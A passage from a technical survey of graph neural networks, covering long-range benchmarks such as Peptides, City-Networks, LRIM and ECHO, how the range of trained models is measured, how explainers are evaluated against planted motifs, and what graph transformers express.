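To test whether global architectures help, researchers needed tasks that depend on distant nodes. The usual molecular benchmarks were unsuitable because their graphs average about 25 nodes, and on one of them, ZINC, models that count substructures gain nothing from counting those with more than seven nodes.

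Dwivedi and colleagues assembled five new datasets using three criteria. The graphs had to be large enough for over-squashing to matter, the task had to plausibly involve distant nodes, and the graph's overall structure had to be relevant. They did not try to prove that the tasks were long-range, because they expected tasks that allow such a proof to be toy problems.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Average nodes | Average diameter |
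|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC-SP | The object class of each region in an image | 479 | 28 |
| COCO-SP | The same, for a larger set of images | 477 | 27 |
| PCQM-Contact | Which atoms more than five hops apart lie within 3.5 ångströms of each other | 30 | 10 |
| Peptides-func | The biological functions of a peptide | 151 | 57 |
| Peptides-struct | Properties of a peptide's three-dimensional shape | 151 | 57 |

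The two image tasks are node-level. Each node is a patch of similar pixels, and edges join patches that share a border. The two peptide tasks are graph-level. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and their graphs are long and thin.

In the first experiments, transformers did best on most of the datasets, with the clearest lead on the peptides. Dwivedi and colleagues took this to confirm that the tasks need long-range interactions. Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) then repeated the comparison with better-tuned models in *Where Did the Gap Go?*. The table shows the original and new scores for GPS and for GatedGCN, a message-passing network that learns how much of each message to let through.

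| Dataset and measure | GatedGCN, first | GatedGCN, retuned | GPS, first | GPS, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func, precision (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Peptides-struct, error (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| PascalVOC-SP, F1 (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| COCO-SP, F1 (higher is better) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The transformer no longer led on either peptide task. Even the plain GCN, among the weakest models in the first round, matched the best known results on Peptides-struct.

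Most of this improvement came from replacing the message-passing networks' linear readout with a two-layer perceptron, which closed almost the entire gap on Peptides-struct. Tönshoff and colleagues concluded that the peptide labels seem to depend nonlinearly on information from the whole graph. A linear readout cannot compute such a function from local vectors. GPS was less sensitive to the change because each of its layers already processes global information.

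On the image tasks, much of the gain came from rescaling the input features, which were in very different units in the earlier experiments. On PCQM-Contact, GPS's small lead vanished after tuning but came back when the researchers removed self-matches from the list of candidate pairs. Transformers kept a clear advantage only on the image tasks. Tönshoff and colleagues suggested that either models can solve the other tasks without long-range interactions, or transformers are no better at using such interactions.

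### Range on images and peptides

Scores alone could not decide between these explanations, so Bamberger and colleagues measured the range of the trained models.

An initial experiment tested whether a model's range reflects the range of its task. GCNs of different depths were trained on a task with a known range, reproducing five rounds of neighbour averaging on a line of nodes. Deeper networks made smaller errors, and their ranges were closer to the true one. The same happened in a graph-level version of the task. If a model solves a task almost perfectly, its range is therefore a reasonable estimate of the task's range.

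No model solves the real benchmarks that well, so Bamberger and colleagues instead compared architectures to see whether those with a longer range scored better. They trained three message-passing networks (GCN, GINE and GatedGCN), a GCN with a virtual node, GPS, and a transformer without message passing. They then estimated each model's range on 500 image graphs from PascalVOC-SP, which they call VOCSuperpixels, and on 200 graphs for each peptide task.

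| | VOCSuperpixels (node-level) | Peptides-func (graph-level) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of GCN, in hops | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Range of GPS, in hops | 9.2 | 19.1 |
| Average distance between two nodes | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Do models with a longer range score better? | Yes | No |

On VOCSuperpixels, the message-passing networks settled at a range of two to three hops, and both transformers reached about ten. Adding a virtual node to the GCN increased both its range and its score. On the peptide tasks, the message-passing networks stayed at about one hop after the first round of training. They also outperformed the two transformers, and adding a virtual node helped little or not at all. VOCSuperpixels, the node-level task, thus appears to be long-range, while the graph-level peptide tasks appear to be short-range.

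GPS may have a long range partly because it averages over all nodes. On both datasets, its range is close to the average distance between two nodes, as it would be for a model that weighted every node equally. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that GPS does roughly this, and that such averaging may be useful for images but not for peptides. If they are right, a range of nine hops does not mean that GPS relies on particular distant regions, and a subgraph explanation would have no small set of distant nodes to select.

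Control experiments make it less likely that the pattern merely reflects the architectures. On Cora, a citation network whose task is known to be short-range, a transformer learned about the same range as a GCN, so global attention does not force a model to have a long range. On two other node-level tasks, adding a virtual node greatly increased the range without improving the score.

The measured ranges also depend on how distance is defined. Bamberger and colleagues repeated the measurements with resistance distance, which treats two nodes as closer if many routes connect them. All the ranges on VOCSuperpixels then fell below 1, though models with a longer range still scored better.

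A more serious limitation of the peptide result is that the measured ranges cover only the layers before pooling. They exclude the deep readout, which, according to Tönshoff and colleagues, made message-passing networks competitive on Peptides-struct.

For example, if every peptide were a straight rod of evenly spaced atoms with equal masses, its moment of inertia, one of the properties in Peptides-struct, would grow with the cube of the number of atoms. The readout could add up the atoms and cube the total, so the message-passing layers would not have to carry any signals. As in the earlier squared model, the range before pooling would be zero even though every pair of atoms interacts.

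The measurements therefore show only that message passing does not need to carry signals far on the peptide tasks. This is less settled for Peptides-func than for Peptides-struct, because DRew, a network that passes messages over several hops at once, scored 0.72 on Peptides-func, against 0.69 for the retuned GCN. Bamberger and colleagues attribute such gains more to how these models pass information than to how far they pass it, since the models also give special weight to nearby nodes.

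### City road networks

Other researchers responded to the doubts about the benchmark by building tasks designed to require distant information. *Towards Quantifying Long-Range Interactions in Graph Machine Learning* (Liang, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2026) uses the road networks of Paris, Shanghai, Los Angeles and London, with junctions as nodes and road segments as edges. Each graph has more than 100,000 nodes, and *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2025) reports typical diameters of 100 to over 400 hops.

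City-Networks is a node-level benchmark in which the model sorts road junctions into ten classes by eccentricity, a measure of how far a node is from the most distant nodes. Computing exact eccentricities on such large graphs would take too long, so the labels use only the area within 16 hops of each junction, according to the PyTorch Geometric documentation for *torch_geometric.datasets.CityNetwork*. The task therefore requires information from far beyond a junction's immediate surroundings, but 16 message-passing layers cover everything that determines a label.

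Global connections have brought mixed results. Shirzad and Sutherland (2026), in *Global Communication or Graph-Specific Memory?*, note that the transformer SGFormer often did worse than basic message-passing networks in the benchmark's own experiments. The best results came from Exphormer, which limits attention to a small set of edges.

Models for City-Networks are also trained and tested on the same graph, with only some of its nodes labeled during training. Shirzad and Sutherland argue that good scores in this setting cannot show that a model needs global communication.

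The argument concerns transformers that save computation by not comparing every pair of nodes. In each layer, these models write a summary of the whole graph into a fixed-size shared memory that every node reads. A virtual node works the same way. If the graph and its features never change, the trained model writes the same summary every time, so the memory is another set of constants.

To confirm this, Shirzad and Sutherland trained four models on four datasets, stored the contents of each memory, and removed the part of the model that computed them. The outputs stayed the same, except for rounding differences.

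They then removed that part before training and learned the numbers in the memory directly by gradient descent. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy included zero, and the average change was no more than one percentage point. In the other two, DIFFormer did 2.0 points better on Cora with its original memory, and NodeFormer did 2.4 points better on PubMed with the directly learned one.

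Shirzad and Sutherland tested two models on three of the cities in City-Networks. The differences in average accuracy ranged from 1.5 points in favour of the original memory to 1.6 points in favour of the learned one. Five runs per comparison are too few to prove that the two approaches are equivalent, and Shirzad and Sutherland call their evidence preliminary.

Another experiment used a target that is a weighted average of signals from the whole graph. On Cora, 94.5 per cent of the weight typically came from nodes more than two hops away. A network with only two message-passing layers still explained 91 per cent of the variation in the target. On the other three graphs, it explained 87, 51 and 93 per cent.

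This was possible because training and testing used the same graph. Each node's features described its position relative to 64 landmark nodes, so a model could learn which values go with which positions without gathering the distant signals. Because explanations describe the model rather than the task, a faithful explanation of the two-layer network would contain nothing beyond two hops, even though the true target depends on the whole graph.

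The argument does not apply to full attention or to Exphormer's attention along edges, because neither passes everything through a fixed-size memory. It also does not apply when the model receives a new input every time, as in the Long Range Graph Benchmark.

### A physics task with a known formula

Mathys, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *LRIM*, based their benchmark on the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Each node on a square grid has a spin $s_i$ of +1 or −1. The opposite edges of the grid connect, so it has no boundary. The model has to predict the energy of each node from a known formula:

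$$y_i=s_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{s_j}{r_{ij}^{\,2.6}}.$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between nodes $i$ and $j$. Every node affects every label, so the task is provably long-range, but it is another node-level task. The exponent of 2.6 is for the harder of two versions.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Spectral Limits of Polynomial Graph Filters on the Long-Range Ising Model Benchmark*, compiled scores for all five grid sizes. The scores are base-10 logarithms of the mean squared error, so a decrease of 1 means a tenfold smaller error.

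| Number of nodes | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting zero everywhere | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Best published graph network, trained at the same size | −4.7 | −4.9 | none | none | none |
| Best published graph network, trained on 256 nodes | (above) | −1.1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Dilated convolutional network | −5.0 | −4.9 | −4.3 | −3.9 | −3.4 |
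| Model with the same form as the formula | −12.5 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −12.2 | −11.2 |

The best published graph network comes from *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026). The dilated network is an image-processing model that skips over grid points to reach farther. It matches the graph network at the two smallest sizes, but both networks are far below the best possible accuracy.

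A task can be provably long-range and still depend mostly on nearby nodes. On the grid with 1,024 nodes, a formula limited to nodes within a distance of 4 cuts the error by a factor of about 90 compared with predicting zero. With a limit of 16, the formula scores −3.7. The best graph network scores better, which suggests that it uses nodes farther away than 16. A subgraph around the target would therefore explain most of a typical prediction, but not the small remainder that the benchmark is designed to test.

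Low scores can also have causes other than distance. On a grid, two rounds of simple message passing reach the node two steps ahead by one route and the diagonal neighbour by two routes, so the diagonal neighbour gets twice the weight, but the formula requires about 2.5 times. Further rounds can change this ratio only by also changing the weights of more distant nodes. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi proved that no number of such rounds can get a model with the formula's overall form below −2.7 on 1,024 nodes. Nonlinear networks can avoid this limit.

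### Diameters, distances and molecules

The five long-range tasks of Miglior and colleagues form a benchmark called ECHO. Its 10,080 synthetic graphs come from six families, including grids, trees and ladders, and many have bottlenecks. The molecular tasks use 170,000 molecules for charges and 196,000 for energies, with labels from quantum-mechanical calculations.

The table shows average errors for six of the models that Miglior and colleagues tested. GRIT, like GPS, is a graph transformer. A-DGN and SWAN pass messages only between neighbours but follow equations designed to keep signals from fading.

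| Model | Diameter (graph) | Energy (graph) | Eccentricity (node) | Distance from source (node) | Charge (node, thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 3.8 | 28.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| DRew | 1.2 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| A-DGN | 1.2 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| SWAN | 1.1 | 12.6 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| GPS | 2.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| GRIT | 1.0 | 25.5 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 7.1 |

The diameters are spread evenly from 17 to 40, so always guessing the middle value would give an average error of 6. The plain GCN does only moderately better, while GRIT is typically off by one hop. SWAN and A-DGN come very close to GRIT without global attention, so success on a long-range task does not require a global architecture.

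Newer models have improved on these results. Lu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Depth Aggregation in Graph Transformers for Long-Range Graph Reasoning*, modified GPS and GRIT to adjust, separately for each node, how much they use the results of earlier layers. This reduced both models' errors on all five tasks, and on each task one of the two modified models had the lowest error among the methods compared. *NearFormer* (2026) ranks first on eccentricity in its own comparison but behind several other models on diameter.

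Models are also less accurate at distances longer than those they trained on. In *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization*, A-DGN had an average error of 1.2 on diameters of up to 30 hops and 2.0 on diameters from 31 to 40. For the distance from a marked source, its error rose from 0.2 within the training range to 5.2 beyond it.

### Which graph-level tasks are long-range

The diameter is the strongest case, because we can prove that local information is not enough to determine it. For example, consider two trees of 31 nodes, each with three arms that meet at a central node. The diameter is 20 in the tree whose arms have ten nodes each, and 25 in the tree whose arms have 20, five and five nodes.

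Each tree consists of three paths that meet at a central node. Every neighbourhood of radius two occurs equally often in both trees, so if all nodes have the same features, a network with two message-passing layers produces the same collection of final vectors for both. No readout, however deep, can then tell the trees apart, so none can compute both diameters correctly. A deep readout can, however, compute a property such as the rod's moment of inertia from a count.

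The nodes in ECHO have random features, so a powerful readout could in principle reconstruct the graph from overlapping neighbourhoods, but there is little sign that this happens. Miglior and colleagues found that deeper networks did better than shallow ones, while the depth of the readout seemed to make no difference. On the peptide tasks, however, a deeper readout was the main source of improvement.

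The argument that predicting molecular energy requires long-range information is based on physics and the same depth tests. Miglior and colleagues point out that total energy is not a sum of separate atomic energies, because it includes interactions among all the electrons and nuclei. This shows that distant atoms interact, but not how much those interactions contribute to the predictions. Each atom's features also include its distance from the molecule's centre of mass, so even a local model receives some information about the overall shape.

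Error on the energy task is only loosely related to global reach. GRIT can connect any two atoms, but its error of 25.5 is almost as large as the plain GCN's. GCNII, a message-passing network without global attention, has an error of 13.2. GPS has the lowest error in the original comparison, so global connections may help, but the model's design clearly matters too.

It is still unresolved whether the peptide tasks, the best-known graph-level tasks in the Long Range Graph Benchmark, are long-range. The answer depends on what happens in the readout. Measuring that would require the second-derivative version of range, which Bamberger and colleagues plan to apply to real benchmarks.

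## Tests of explainers on tasks whose answer is known

For most real predictions, nobody knows which parts of the graph the model used, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. Researchers therefore build graphs in which a known feature determines the label, train a model to predict the label, and check whether the explainer returns that feature. In BA-2Motif, for example, each graph is a random network with a five-node motif attached, either a house or a ring. The label is the type of motif, and the correct explanation is the five motif nodes. Researchers can also take real molecules and write the labelling rule themselves, such as "contains a phosphorus atom".

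Most explainers score every node or edge, so we can compare their rankings with the answer key. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random node from the key outranks a random node outside it. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average. For Jaccard similarity, which is stricter, we take as many top-ranked nodes as the key contains and divide the number of nodes in both sets by the number in at least one. If four of the top five nodes belong to a five-node motif, the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67.

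### Other cues and unfamiliar graphs

A correct explainer can still get a low score, because the model may not use the planted cause. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several such problems that Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer described in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). A model that has to tell motif A from motif B can detect only B and answer "A" by default, in which case an explainer is correct not to highlight motif A. A model may also need only part of a motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle inside a house motif was enough for the right prediction in nearly all cases.

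Ring counting shows how different the model's cue can be. In a connected molecule, the number of rings follows from the numbers of bonds and atoms:

$$\text{rings}=\text{bonds}-\text{atoms}+1=1+\sum_v\Big(\frac{d_v}{2}-1\Big),$$

where $d_v$ is the number of bonds at atom $v$, ignoring hydrogen. Naphthalene has 11 bonds and 10 atoms, so it has two rings. A model with a sum readout can compute this without locating a single ring. Atoms with three bonds add a half, atoms with two add nothing, and atoms at the end of a chain subtract a half. A faithful explanation of such a model would give no credit to many ring atoms, and it would score badly against a key that marks the rings.

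Another problem is that some explainers run the model on fragments, which can be unlike the graphs it was trained on. If a molecule of 35 atoms contains one phosphorus atom, the smallest explanation is a single node. The model never received such a graph in training, so its output may reveal little about how it treats phosphorus in a whole molecule. If removing some atoms changes the prediction, the cause may be that those atoms mattered or only that the altered molecule is unlike the training data. This problem affects GNNExplainer, SubgraphX, and most measures of faithfulness. Scoring an explanation against a known answer requires no altered graphs, but the explainer may have used them to produce the explanation.

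Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, reduce the problem for graph attention networks (GATs), which pass messages between neighbours and learn how much weight to give each one. They set an edge's raw attention score to zero instead of deleting the edge. They do this before the network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so the weights are still a combination the network could normally produce.

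*GInX-Eval* (2023) also aims to test explanations without giving the model unfamiliar graphs. It compares explainers with a random ranking of edges, the answer key, and the reversed answer key. *B-cos GNNs* cites it as evidence that several popular post-hoc explainers do no better than a random ranking, despite high AUROC scores. Agreement with the answer key therefore does not establish that an explanation is faithful.

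### When the cause is one motif

B-cos GNNs are networks whose predictions split exactly into contributions from single nodes. Ordinary layers multiply their input by weights and then apply a nonlinear function. A B-cos layer instead computes

$$f(x)=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x,w)\big),$$

where $w$ is a weight vector of length 1. With $B$ above 1, the output is large only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. The whole network then equals a table of weights $W(x)$ multiplied by the input, and the table itself depends on the input. Multiplying each node's features by their weights gives that node's contribution.

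The researchers compared B-cos networks with GSAT and with two explainers, GNNExplainer and integrated gradients, applied to an ordinary network. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from blank to its actual values. Besides BA-2Motif, they used digits converted to graphs and a new set of molecules, each with two identical halogen atoms on a benzene ring. For each molecule, the model had to identify the halogen and its two positions. The table gives Jaccard similarity to the key.

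| Method | House or ring | Halogens on benzene | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| B-cos | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

On the house and ring graphs, 0.57 corresponds to between three and four correct nodes out of five. B-cos explanations took under a millisecond on these graphs, compared with 291 milliseconds for GNNExplainer. The design reduced accuracy on two real molecular datasets, where F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73, but on the digits F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.93. The researchers could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy on every dataset, so the comparison may understate GSAT's performance.

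All three causes are motifs or the visible part of a digit, and all the tasks are graph-level. An exact split into node contributions would be less informative about joint effects. In the earlier squared model, this split would give each node 4 of the 16 units, the same as the Shapley values, and would not show the contributions from pairs of nodes.

### Counts and absences in molecules

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) defines seven yes-or-no tasks on 50,000 drug-like molecules from a public database. Some tasks concern a single atom or a motif, and two concern the number or size of rings. The main model was a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' vectors and passes the sum through a small neural network.

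| Does the molecule contain... | "Yes" labels (%) | Molecules with no marked part (%) | Share of atoms marked, where any are (%) | F1 of the GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 2 | 98 | 4 | 100 |
| Phosphorus | 13 | 87 | 4 | 100 |
| A halogen | 56 | 44 | 6 | 100 |
| An indole (two particular rings joined together) | 37 | 63 | 31 | 98 |
| A pattern known to cause false positives in drug screening | 33 | 67 | 34 | 93 |
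| More than four rings | 30 | 1 | 64 | 100 |
| A ring of more than six atoms | 6 | 1 | 50 | 93 |

If the task is to detect boron and a molecule has none, no atom explains the negative answer better than any other. Proszewska and colleagues call this a null explanation and require the explainer's scores to contain no outliers. An explanation passes if no score is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third. When the answer key marks part of the molecule, they use AUROC instead. The table shows average results for atoms in the GIN, and its last row is for a hypothetical method that gives every atom the same score.

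| Method | Null explanations passed | AUROC for marked parts |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Saliency | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Same score for every atom | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The methods that find motifs best, such as the gradient methods guided backpropagation and saliency, also tend to highlight something when the motif is absent. GNNExplainer does better when the motif is absent but is close to chance at finding one that is present. Giving every atom the same score would average 0.75 over the two columns, while the best combination of model and explainer that Proszewska and colleagues tested averaged 0.69.

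The explainers found single atoms most easily and rings least easily, whether the task was to count rings or to detect large ones. The GIN counts rings almost perfectly, but it may do so from bonds and atoms, as in the formula above, in which case the answer key is wrong for this model. The GIN may not detect large rings at all. Only 6 per cent of molecules have one, so a model that always answers "no" would have an F1 of about 92 if the measure weights each class by its size. The GIN's 93 is barely higher, so poor explanations of its predictions reveal little about the explainers.

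The ring keys also show the limits of using subgraphs to explain counts. Almost every molecule has a marked part, including most of those labeled "no", so the key appears to mark the rings whether the molecule is above or below the threshold. Even if an explainer highlights three rings perfectly, its output does not show that the model needed five. Large keys are also difficult for explainers in other benchmarks. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) observed that leading explainers fail on graphs whose true explanation has many nodes and edges.

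Proszewska and colleagues suspect that message passing contributes to these errors by spreading information to neighbouring atoms, since some methods highlighted atoms next to the right ones. They also found that explanations were better for models that predicted better, especially for the false-positive patterns.

Explainers can have trouble with counts even in a single neighbourhood. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) trains a one-layer linear network to predict whether a node has more red or blue neighbours, with most nodes grey. If a node has three red neighbours, one blue and six grey, GNNExplainer keeps the three red edges and drops the other seven. The user cannot tell that the blue neighbour counted against the prediction and the grey ones had no effect. Plain gradients make this distinction, and running GNNExplainer again with "blue"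 as the target label also recovers the missing evidence.

He and colleagues traced this behaviour to the way GNNExplainer adjusts its mask. GNNExplainer keeps an edge if strengthening it raises the output at every weight, and drops it if strengthening it lowers the output at every weight. Few edges switched between raising and lowering the output as their weight changed from 1 to 0 on five real node-level datasets, but almost all did on three graph-level datasets. Whether an edge supports a graph-level prediction may therefore depend on the weight at which we test it, which makes a mask harder to interpret.

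### Labels that describe a whole random graph

Some labels do not depend on a motif. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained models to distinguish two kinds of 300-node random graph. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges join random pairs of nodes. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones, which creates a few large hubs.

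Because no particular subgraph identifies either kind, the researchers examined GNNExplainer's scores for node features instead. Each node had four features:

- its degree (number of edges)
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, which measures how many of its neighbours are joined to each other
- its core number, the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a subgraph whose nodes all have at least $k$ edges within it

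The researchers expected degree to matter most, since the two kinds of graph differ in theory mainly in their degree distribution. All the models were 100 per cent accurate, but neighbours' degree and core number often scored at least as high as degree. The scores also changed with the architecture, number of layers, length of the node vectors and random seed, except that the clustering coefficient consistently scored low.

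They then repeated the test with randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and US airports. For each network, the first class of graphs kept only the numbers of nodes and edges, the second also kept every node's degree, and the third also kept how often nodes of different degrees were joined. Accuracy was again perfect, and the feature scores varied even more with depth.

The mismatch with theory is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than it appears, because the expected answer is doubtful. The first two kinds of graph had nearly the same number of edges, so both had an average degree of about 6. The models' readout averages over nodes, so raw degrees cannot separate the classes until the network has transformed or combined them. Neighbours' average degree is a valid cue, because it is higher in graphs with hubs even after averaging over nodes. Core number is also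 valid, because virtually every node in these Barabási–Albert graphs has a core number of 3 by construction, while Erdős–Rényi graphs contain some nodes with fewer than three edges.

The changes between random seeds are harder to dismiss, but a retrained model may rely on different features, or GNNExplainer may give different answers for similar models. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov could not tell which was the cause. Running the explainer repeatedly on one fixed model would help to distinguish them. Either way, a feature score from one model is a poor basis for conclusions about what distinguishes the graphs themselves.

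### Self-explainable models that hide the cause

Planted answers can also expose explanations that have nothing to do with the task. In the coloured-node task, for example, a self-explainable GNN can report a green or violet node while its selector secretly compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. Azzolin and colleagues looked for such explanations with the test described earlier, which they call the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST):

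$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big).$$

Here $f$ is the whole model, $R$ is the explanation, $G'$ is the explanation plus some part of the remaining graph, and $d$ is the difference between predictions.

Suppose a graph has six red nodes, four blue, one green and one violet, and the explanation is the green node. A common test deletes everything else. Red and blue are then tied at zero, so the selector chooses green again and the prediction stays the same. Deleting edges doesn't change the prediction either, because the task depends only on the number of nodes of each colour. But if we remove three red nodes, blue outnumbers red and the prediction flips, which shows that the green node was not sufficient.

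The table compares EST with the common test on normally trained models. SST2P consists of sentences converted to graphs, each with one comma and one full stop added. DIR is a self-explainable GNN that selects a fixed share of the nodes, here 10 per cent.

| Task and model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by deleting everything else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes, GSAT | 100 | 59 | 12 |
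| Mutagenicity, GSAT | 81 | 65 | 51 |
| Mutagenicity, SMGNN | 78 | 75 | 62 |
| Sentence sentiment, DIR | 83 | 50 | 38 |
| Sentence sentiment, SMGNN | 83 | 4 | 2 |
| Sentence sentiment, GSAT | 84 | 0 | 0 |

On mutagenicity, both models often highlighted single atoms that give little information about the class, rather than functional groups. On the sentences, DIR highlighted punctuation and common words, while SMGNN highlighted emotional words. GSAT passed every test on the sentences by selecting the entire sentence. EST cannot detect this failure because it checks only whether an explanation leaves out something important, not whether it includes irrelevant parts.

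EST may reject some sound explanations because the altered graphs are unfamiliar to the model, but Azzolin and colleagues accept this so that it misses fewer misleading ones. They also trained a model to give explanations that closely match a human answer key while relying on features outside those explanations. A high score against a key is therefore especially weak evidence that a self-explainable model's explanations are faithful if someone else trained the model.

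### Paths to a distant node

The Infection benchmark tests explainers on predictions whose known cause links a node to another part of the graph. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses an early version, in which the model predicts which nodes are sick after a disease has spread by one step. In the later version by Faber and colleagues, the model predicts each node's distance from the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the path between the two.

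A test by He and colleagues used random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and a four-layer network that made no errors on the test graph. It compared two ways to find the most relevant walk through the network's layers. The approximate search by Xiong and colleagues recovered the true path in 91 per cent of cases, and an exact search recovered it in 99 per cent in about the same time. In their own experiments, Xiong and colleagues found the true path among the top five walks 94 per cent of the time. Assembling paths from the individual edges that scored highest worked clearly worse.

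Methods that score single edges had mixed results. Shin and colleagues tested nine of them on two kinds of three-layer attention network, GAT and GATv2, a revised GAT that computes attention more flexibly. One benchmark was BA-Shapes, a node-level task in which the answer is a nearby house motif. The table gives AUROC for some of these methods.

| Method | House, GAT | Path, GAT | House, GATv2 | Path, GATv2 |
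|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Average attention | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PGExplainer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

FastDnX was the best method for the motif and almost the worst for the path, so a ranking based on motifs may not hold for other causes. GATT, which Shin and colleagues developed, follows each edge's influence to the target, while simple averaging ignores the later steps. If an edge has an attention weight of 0.9 in the first layer and the next step towards the target has a weight of 0.25, that route adds $0.9\times0.25=0.225$ to the edge's GATT score.

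An explainer with a good AUROC may still not give the user a readable path. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that individual explanations on Infection were difficult to match to the true path, even for the explainers with the highest average agreement.

The benchmark is also easier than its description suggests. The paths are at most three or four hops long, because the networks have only three or four layers. Every node on a path helps to connect its two ends, so a connected subgraph is the right form of explanation here, though it would not be for two distant groups that interact only in a readout.

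The key also omits half of the reason for each label. A node is three hops from infection if a path of length three connects it to an infected node and no shorter path does, but the key contains only the three-hop path. He and colleagues left out nodes with no infected node within four hops, since their label depends entirely on the absence of a nearby infected node and there is no path to mark.

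### Distant causes in graph-level tasks

Infection is a node-level task. A brief literature search found no graph-level test deliberately built around a long-range cause, although one may exist. The closest is Fluoride-Carbonyl, a set of 8,700 molecules that Proszewska and colleagues list among existing benchmarks. Its correct explanations involve two chemical groups, which can be in different parts of a molecule, but the benchmark does not control the distance between them.

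A direct test could label a graph positive only if it contains two particular motifs at least ten hops apart. The negative graphs could contain the same motifs closer together, so that detecting each motif separately would not be enough. The answer key would mark the two motifs and, separately, the nodes on the shortest route between them, since the label depends on that route's length. However, the marked nodes alone could not show that no shorter route exists.

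## Looking inside graph transformers and other models with global connections

Most of these tests used message-passing networks. Graph transformers provide another kind of evidence because they compute an attention weight for every pair of nodes, and we can inspect each weight directly, however far apart the nodes are. What we can learn from the weights depends on what other information the model receives about the graph.

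### How a graph transformer uses the edges

Attention ignores the edges, so designers supplement each node's features with numbers that describe its position in the graph. *Graph Transformers* (Shehzad, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of these positional encodings. The table gives three of them for the path 1 — 2 — 3.

| Encoding | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hops to nodes 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
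| Coordinate from a Laplacian eigenvector | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Chance of being at nodes 1, 2 and 3 after two random steps | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The second row comes from an eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian, $I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $A$ shows which nodes are joined and $D$ gives each node's number of neighbours. The matrix's eigenvectors act as coordinates for the nodes, and this one puts the two ends of the path on opposite sides.

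These encodings complicate subgraph explanations. They can depend on the whole graph, so a node's input may contain information about distant nodes before the first layer. An explainer that deletes an edge can either recompute the encodings, which may change the inputs of distant nodes, or keep the old encodings, which still contain information about the deleted edge.

Most graph transformers also include message passing. *DARTS-GT* (Chakraborty and Minary, 2025) describes several designs. GPS runs message passing and attention side by side in every layer, while GraphTrans runs all its message-passing layers first. Graphormer has no separate message passing but adjusts attention scores based on the distance between nodes. In GPS, attention weights cover only one of the two routes information takes, and Chakraborty and Minary point out that it is unclear which route accounts for the model's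 accuracy.

### What global attention can express

Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic*, worked out which properties GPS can recognise without positional encodings. In their main setting, the model has to give a yes-or-no answer at every node. Message passing alone can handle statements about a node's surroundings, such as "this atom has at least two oxygen neighbours". Attention adds statements of the form "some node in the graph has property $\varphi$", written $\langle G\rangle\varphi$. The earlier rule "every node has an edge" then becomes

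$$\neg\langle G\rangle\neg\Diamond\top,$$

which means that no node in the graph lacks a neighbour.

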